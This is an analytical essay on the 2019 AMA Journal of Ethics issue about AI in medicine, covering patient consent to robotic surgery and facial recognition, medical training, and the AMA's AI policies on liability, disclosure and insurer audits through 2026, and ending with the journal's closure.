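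It is hard to say exactly what the surgeon does and what the software does. Dr L tells Mr K that the software plans where her tools will go. Schiff and Borenstein say that she is responsible for the plan and that the system guides the tools. Both accounts can be true if the software proposes a plan and she approves it. But then Mr K should know how closely she checks the plan, because a surgeon who approves it at a glance hands over much more of the job than one who works through it.

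Schiff and Borenstein recommend responding to patients' fears, and expect a professional account of the benefits and risks to correct inaccurate ideas about AI. They do not say what Dr L should do if Mr K understands everything and still refuses the robot. He is entitled to refuse, and may have good reasons. The Mazor system helps with procedures such as fixing the spine with implants, but surgeons can often relieve pressure from a herniated disc without implants. Mr K could fairly ask what the robot adds to his operation. Dr L would then have to tell him whether she can operate without it, how her results compare, and whether another surgeon would be a better choice.

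To show that Mr K is not unusual, Schiff and Borenstein cite a 2016 survey by the consultancy PwC of 12,000 people in 12 countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Only 47% were willing to have a robot perform minor surgery, and only 37% major surgery. But the question was about a robot operating "instead of a doctor", whereas Dr L will be in the room, holding the tools. The survey suggests that people dislike the idea of surgery without a surgeon, but it does not measure how many would turn down a surgeon with a guidance system. Part of Dr L's task is to find out whether Mr K thinks she is offering surgery by a robot alone or surgery that she performs with a robot's guidance.

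Luxton worries about the opposite reaction. A patient who hears that her oncologist has consulted Watson may expect too much of her treatment because she imagines a superintelligent machine behind it. He wants physicians to present such tools as decision assistants, never as decision makers, and to be clear about their limits. This would help Mr K too, as long as the program really is only an assistant. If a physician nearly always accepts a program's recommendation, calling it an assistant misleads the patient about who is deciding.

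Luxton bases the duty to inform patients on trust, which he calls the foundation of the patient-physician relationship. Neither he nor Schiff and Borenstein cite a study of what happens to trust when patients learn that a program was involved. Trust might well fall, at least at first, among patients who had never thought about the software. That would be a reason to explain the software better rather than keep quiet about it, because Mr K's right to decide does not depend on whether the facts reassure him. In Texas, the 2025 law on AI records already requires clinicians who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients.

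### Consent when the camera is always on

Nicole Martinez-Martin's article is about facial recognition, which patients may not notice. The software maps a face, stores the result as a template and compares it with others or searches it for patterns. Clinicians can use the app Face2Gene to help diagnose genetic disorders from facial features. Other developers were working on systems to detect pain or depression, estimate how long someone will live, stop elderly patients from wandering off, or confirm that a patient has swallowed a pill.

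Martinez-Martin argues that patients should consent both to being photographed and to the particular purposes for which software will analyze the image, because the same photograph can be used to answer questions nobody had in mind when taking it. Removing the patient's name may not help much, since some experts doubt that anyone can make a face truly anonymous.

She is less firm about using patients' images to improve the software. She notes that this resembles quality improvement research, for which hospitals do not usually need consent, and suggests that they consult the community about their practices. The comparison could make her rule ineffective, because almost any company could describe its use of patients' photographs as improving its product. Consulting the community also does not replace asking the patients whose photographs are used.

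Incidental findings are another difficulty. A clinic might photograph a woman to confirm her identity, only for the software to detect signs of a genetic disorder. Telling her could lead to early treatment, or to months of worry over a false alarm. Martinez-Martin wants hospitals and developers to decide in advance which analyses a system will run and when to tell patients the results. Running fewer analyses seems the better protection, because a clinic that doesn't check for a disorder has no finding to disclose.

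US law protects such a patient only in part:

- **Medical privacy.** The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers full-face photographs held by health care organizations, clinicians and their business associates. A patient who uploads the same photograph to a consumer app may have much less protection. Illinois and a few other states limit how companies use biometric data.
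- **Genetic discrimination.** The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 does not apply, because reading a disorder from a face does not meet the law's definition of a genetic test.
- **Disability discrimination.** Martinez-Martin thinks the Americans with Disabilities Act would probably not apply either, if the condition has not yet shown itself.

An employer could therefore use a staff photograph to get roughly the same information that the 2008 act bars it from getting through a blood sample. Martinez-Martin suggests that employers may want to use facial recognition in wellness programs to predict longevity and hold down health care costs.

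She also warns that facial recognition may work less well for racial groups that are scarce in the training images. Of the remedies she mentions, collecting images from a wider range of people addresses this directly, while software that explains its results would at most help a clinician spot the problem. Her example is a program said to identify gay men from photographs, which may simply have relied on grooming and dress. She writes that its developers meant to illustrate bias, but the source she cites is an essay by their critics.

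Surveillance can also damage trust even when the software makes no errors. Martinez-Martin thinks the safety benefits for dementia patients could outweigh the intrusion, but she doubts this is true of checking whether patients take their pills, since the monitoring may not work well enough to justify treating them as suspects. She seems right about the pills, because a patient who stops a drug over its side effects is more likely to tell a physician who asks than one who monitors them by camera. The dementia case is harder than she allows, because many of these patients cannot give the informed consent that the rest of her argument relies on. Someone else would have to consent for them, often a relative or a care home that finds the monitoring convenient.

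### What medical students should learn

Explaining robots, error rates and incidental findings takes skills that medical schools have not always put first. Wartman and Combs argue in the AMA Journal of Ethics that schools still train students mainly to absorb information, though there is now more of it than anyone can hold in mind. They blame this for some of the distress among medical students, and think that wellness programs treat the students when the trouble lies in the curriculum. They propose four priorities:

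1. finding and using knowledge, in place of memorizing it
2. working with AI programs and managing them
3. understanding probabilities and explaining them to patients
4. empathy and compassion

The third is the best argued. If a program gives a diagnosis a confidence score of 90%, a physician needs to know whether about 90 of every 100 patients with that score have the disease, and whether the same is true of patients like her own. She then has to put the number into words. Mr K might decide differently if Dr L told him that 2 of 100 patients have a serious complication rather than that 98 of 100 do not. Wartman and Combs draw here on Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who showed that people's choices depend on how the options are worded. But Wartman and Combs go too far in asking for mathematical sophistication in "stochastic processes". Most physicians would benefit more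 from a firm grasp of baseline rates, which would also help them read studies like the one by Chen and colleagues.

The first priority carries a risk that Wartman and Combs do not discuss. A physician who relies on a machine for the facts is poorly equipped to notice its errors. For example, someone has to know enough pathology to question a slide that the machine has marked clear. Wartman and Combs want to keep basic medical information in the curriculum, but they don't say how much of it a physician needs to supervise a program.

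"Reimagining Medical Education in the Age of AI" suggests only that handing some knowledge to AI will "perhaps" free time to teach empathy. Schools could fill that time with something else, and hospitals could use any time that AI saves to schedule more patients. The evidence that the whole system needs replacing is also thin in places. Wartman asked students at one school whether they were being taught in the way they preferred, and none said yes, but few students anywhere would. The paper is probably right, though, that schools will keep rewarding memory as long as licensing exams do, which is why it suggests changing accreditation and licensing first.

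In a companion article, Combs and Combs recommend virtual patients as a safe way to practice, especially for psychiatric interviews, where a shortage of professionals limits students' experience. The simulations are available at any hour and behave the same way every time, but if the designers give a virtual patient a stereotyped history, every student who uses it will rehearse the same stereotype. Combs and Combs also cite research suggesting that a virtual patient's darker skin can trigger students' unconscious bias, and that existing collections may not reflect the diversity of real patients.

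Their most colorful example, Norman, is less relevant than they suppose. Norman was a program for captioning images, although they describe it as a "virtual human". Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exposed it to the darkest parts of Reddit. It shows how bad data can spoil a program, but medical schools have more to fear from designers who never thought to include patients unlike themselves.

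## The issue and the AMA's ethics policy on AI

### The policy came first

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted the association's first policy on AI, H-480.940, eight months before the issue appeared. The AMA (2018) announced the result on June 14. Madara (2018), then the AMA's chief executive, told the US government that the House of Delegates represents every state medical association and every major specialty society. The American Academy of Pediatrics had proposed its own resolution, but the delegates preferred broader recommendations from the AMA's board.

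The policy commits the AMA to promoting well-designed and clinically validated AI that meets five requirements:

1. It follows best practices in user-centered design, particularly for physicians and the rest of the health care team.
2. It is transparent.
3. It conforms to leading standards for reproducibility.
4. Its developers and users look for bias, act on it and avoid making health disparities worse.
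5. It protects people's privacy and keeps their information secure.

The list binds nobody outside the AMA. Its second requirement, transparency, is stated so briefly that nearly everyone in the issue could accept it but interpret it differently. The Andersons might call a program transparent if its maker published the error rates, while Luxton would want an audit trail for each recommendation.

Crigger and Khoury presented the policy in the issue. They took two conditions from the board's background report: AI should augment clinicians' judgment, not replace or override it, and its developers should pay close attention to design, privacy and how hospitals introduce it. Much of their article explains why the five requirements are difficult to meet. Medical records, for example, cover only people who get medical care and rarely describe patients' social circumstances, so a program trained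 on them can reproduce existing inequalities without anyone intending it. They also want predictions to come early enough to change a patient's care, because a program that predicts a death ten minutes ahead could be very accurate but useless.

On privacy, they write that current ways of notifying patients and obtaining their consent are inadequate, and that a program may be able to re-identify a supposedly anonymous record from as few as three data points. They conclude that traditional expectations of privacy "might no longer be attainable", which sits awkwardly with the policy's requirement that developers safeguard privacy. They call for rigorous oversight of how organizations use and transfer data, but do not say who should provide it.

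Crigger and Khoury left two questions open. Lawyers and developers still had to work out who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and nobody yet knew how the patient-physician relationship would change. Sullivan and Schweikart proposed answers to the first question in the same issue, but Crigger and Khoury did not discuss their proposals.

### What the AMA did with the issue

The AMA's ethics staff knew the issue well because some of them had helped write it. Crigger, Sullivan and Schweikart all worked for the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs (CEJA), and Khoury was vice president of the AMA's Environmental Intelligence and Strategic Analytics unit. These connections make it plausible that the issue influenced later policy, but a citation or an acknowledgment would be better evidence.

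The AMA recommended the issue to physicians in February 2019. In *What to tell patients when AI is part of the care team*, it summarized four of the articles, pointed readers to the podcast and offered them continuing medical education credit for reading the journal. Despite the piece's title, the summaries describe what the articles discuss and contain hardly any wording a physician could use with a patient. One summary also fits badly with AMA policy. It repeats the Andersons' view that the black-box problem and automation bias "are not significant from a patient's perspective" without mentioning that the AMA had called for transparent AI in June 2018.

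Outside the AMA, Palmer wrote *What Is the Role of AI in Medicine?* for people who work in patient safety and built the article around the issue. He quoted Rigby, Schiff and Borenstein, Wartman and Combs, and Sullivan and Schweikart, and repeated the doubtful figure of 86% from Tata Consultancy Services. He concluded that medical students must understand AI well enough to "confidently sell the technology to a nervous patient". Schiff and Borenstein wanted nearly the reverse, asking physicians to explain the risks as well as the benefits so that a patient like Mr K could make up his own mind.

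### Payment and liability in June 2019

In 2018, the delegates sent one proposal back to the board for further work. Under that proposal, AI would be funded as an addition to primary care but not required in every patient's care. The board replied with the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019), and the delegates adopted a second policy, H-480.939, in June 2019.

The new policy makes payment for clinical AI conditional on validation and clinical evidence. It opposes penalizing physicians who do not use AI while the standards are still changing, and it opposes insurers and hospitals requiring its use. Luxton had suggested that failing to consult a system like Watson could one day be unethical. The AMA wanted to protect physicians from such pressure until there was enough evidence, which was sensible given what happened to Watson.

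H-480.939 also took up the question of liability that Crigger and Khoury had left open. Its general principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Three rules follow:

- An organization that makes an AI system compulsory is liable if the requirement stops others from reducing the risk.
- The developer of an autonomous system must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry insurance.
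- Anyone who imposes or enforces a gag clause, which forbids users to reveal flaws or injuries, takes on liability for any harm.

These rules do not appear to come from Sullivan and Schweikart's article. The board cited nothing from the issue, although the board's writers were still consulting sources in late February 2019 and interviewed a physician on March 1. They credited the AMA's Council on Legislation with substantial input. They also described a Federal Trade Commission hearing in November 2018, where the developer of IDx-DR testified that developers of autonomous systems must assume liability for them. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and no specialist has to interpret the result. The AMA filed comments agreeing with the developer, so it held this position before the issue came out.

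The AMA wanted to put liability on particular parties, whereas Sullivan and Schweikart favored making the program a legal person or sharing the cost among everyone involved. The board's report also weakens their argument about programs that keep learning. The board noted that developers "locked" the machine learning systems authorized for clinical use at the time, much as Google had frozen its cancer program.

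The rules are least helpful in the most common situation, where a program advises and a physician decides. If a radiologist agrees with a program that has missed a tumor, the program is not autonomous, so only the policy's general principle applies. The developer knows more about the program's errors and the radiologist knows more about the patient, so each could argue that the other was better placed to prevent the harm. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in who is held liable, and its most specific rules assign liability to other people.

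The board's use of "augmented intelligence" is strained for similar reasons. Madara's letter had justified the term on the grounds that general AI did not yet exist. The board justified it instead by saying that AI systems are meant to coexist with human decision-making, and it applied the term even to fully autonomous systems. But IDx-DR is useful because it does a job that would otherwise need a specialist.

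### The 2022 paper and the Code of Medical Ethics

*Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues, 2022), a paper by six AMA staff in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, is the AMA's fullest later statement on the ethics of AI. It suggests that a physician ask whether a program works at all, whether it works for her own patients, and whether it makes them healthier. The second question is the most useful. To answer it, someone must have validated the program on similar patients in a similar setting, and the practice must keep monitoring it. The Swedish test of the Dutch cancer program shows why this matters.

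The paper is directly linked to the issue through two of its authors, Crigger and the journal's editor in chief, Kao. But none of its 40 references is to an article in the issue, even where the subject is the same. For instance, it divides duties among developers, the organizations that introduce a program, and physicians, much as Schiff and Borenstein did. It also has the same problem, because it makes all three parties responsible for having a protocol for correcting bias and another for accountability, which leaves it unclear who has failed when nobody writes one.

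Crigger and colleagues side with Luxton on opacity. They write that physicians will find it difficult to recommend a program if the "box is too black", even if patients lose a possible benefit. They do not consider the Andersons' reply that a patient may care only about accuracy. They also describe the most powerful systems as learning "independent of human control", without mentioning the AMA board's earlier point that developers locked clinical systems before use.

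The paper is not AMA policy, though the AMA turned it into advice for physicians (Smith, *To ID health care AI doctors can trust, answer these 3 questions*). Crigger and colleagues rely on two broad Opinions (pieces of guidance) in the Code of Medical Ethics and cite none devoted to AI. Opinion 1.2.11, on innovation in medical practice, requires a sound scientific basis, minimal risk to patients and meaningful oversight. Opinion 11.2.1, on professionalism in health care systems, requires organizations to monitor the tools they use and make sure that these do not disadvantage identifiable groups of patients.

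General guidance of this kind has the advantage of not going out of date when the technology changes. But it leaves most of the detail to the House of Delegates, whose policies state what the AMA will campaign for. A physician who wants to know whether to mention an AI program to a patient needs guidance on how to behave, which is the Code's purpose.

### Disclosure, oversight and audits

Some of the detail is in a later policy, H-480.931, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). Under this policy, physicians or patients should be told of any use of AI that affects a medical decision at the point of care, and a patient may ask a licensed clinician to review the case. Developers should also disclose where their training data came from, how they validated the program and which groups it may serve badly. Schiff and Borenstein asked companies for similar information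 in 2019.

The same policy would protect physicians from liability for a program's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it. That is fair to a physician whom a company has misled. It could also reward physicians for not asking about error rates, since those who never ask are less likely to learn of a problem. The policy partly deals with this by telling buyers to think carefully before using a program whose developer will not disclose such information.

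The delegates went further in June 2026. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will campaign for laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA also wants the programs that insurers use to review care to be audited at least once a year and after any major change to the model, its data or the clinical guidelines. An insurer that used AI to refuse coverage would have to give the physician and the patient the clinical logic, the evidence and the program's version history. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* adds that the AMA opposes replacing a physician's review with autonomous AI in these decisions.

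The demand for audits makes sense because a patient whose insurer refuses treatment cannot decline the insurer's program the way Mr K could decline the robot, so she depends more on someone else checking it. The rule about the treating physician is harder to reconcile with earlier policy. In 2019, the AMA said that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for the systems' misdiagnoses. If a physician now has to direct such a system, the developer has a new argument that the physician shares the blame.

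Tyroch, a physician, had wanted a firmer policy. Her March 2026 resolution cites a Utah pilot project that lets a company's AI renew prescriptions independently. She asked the AMA to draft model laws declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and barring independent licenses for AI "providers". The delegates asked the AMA to study the licensing question.

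Several of these policies resemble arguments in the issue, but Henry does not mention the issue. Henry links the policies on clinical decision support to a report by the AMA's Council on Science and Public Health. By 2026, concern about opaque and biased programs was so common that the AMA could have come to share it without the 2019 issue.

### Training physicians

The AMA has also adopted policies on teaching about AI. In June 2019, it encouraged the bodies that accredit medical schools and license physicians to study how their standards should deal with AI. It also asked schools to consider what they might drop to make room for the subject. Murphy (2019) lists all ten recommendations in *AMA: Take extra care when applying AI in medical education* and credits them to the AMA's Council on Medical Education, which had long been involved with the curriculum. Wartman and Combs had also thought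 that reform should start with accreditation and licensing, but they wanted to rebuild the curriculum around managing knowledge, while the AMA asked only for study and new material.

In November 2025, the AMA adopted a more specific policy, promising to write model learning objectives and teaching materials on AI and to campaign for funding to train teachers. Knowledgespeak's *AMA adopts new policy to expand AI literacy and strengthen training* connects the policy to the AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI, launched the month before.

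In 2026, the AMA announced a course called the Ethical AI Use in Medicine Series, developed with the Duke Institute for Health Innovation and the Health AI Partnership. Two of its four modules are simulations. In one, physicians decide how far to rely on a program that predicts death and how to explain the risk to patients. In the other, they use an AI scribe to draft notes from a consultation and must check them. The simulations resemble the journal's cases, though teaching through cases is standard in medical ethics. Chen and colleagues had also studied predictions of death in 2019. The announcement calls the course "rooted in our Code of Medical Ethics" and names none of the issue's contributors.

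### The end of the journal

Kao announced the end of the AMA Journal of Ethics in November 2025, the same month the AMA adopted the teaching policy. The journal stopped accepting submissions immediately and published nothing new after December, though it had already invited papers for issues as late as September 2026. Kao promised that the archive, which includes the 2019 issue, would stay online and free to read.

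The AMA gave no reason and told Retraction Watch that it had nothing to add to Kao's statement. The AMA's publishing revenue fell by $2.1 million in 2024, largely because its flagship journals sold less print advertising. The ethics journal carried no advertising, so it did not cause the fall, but a publication with costs and no income is an obvious candidate for cuts when money is short.

Wynia and Parsi (2025), in *In Memoriam*, doubt that the journal closed for financial reasons, since it was never meant to make money. They also consider whether politics played a part, because the journal had published on transgender surgery and segregation in health care, and both subjects had become more inflammatory. However, it had rarely embarrassed the AMA. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and Wynia is sympathetic to the journal, since it had published his work.

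Wynia makes a stronger case about who lost most. He told Retraction Watch that medical students and trainees would feel the loss most acutely because the journal had let them edit its issues. He and Parsi described it as a training ground in bioethics, writing and editing that also drew young physicians into the AMA. Students and trainees already working on the 2026 issues lost their chance to publish them there.

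In KevinMD's *Medical ethics and AI* (2026), a physician called the journal "an aging, and now dead, institution". The AMA has continued its work on the ethics of AI, as the policies and the course of 2026 show, but it gave up a journal in which a student could publish the Andersons' case for trusting an opaque program alongside the AMA's own call for transparency.
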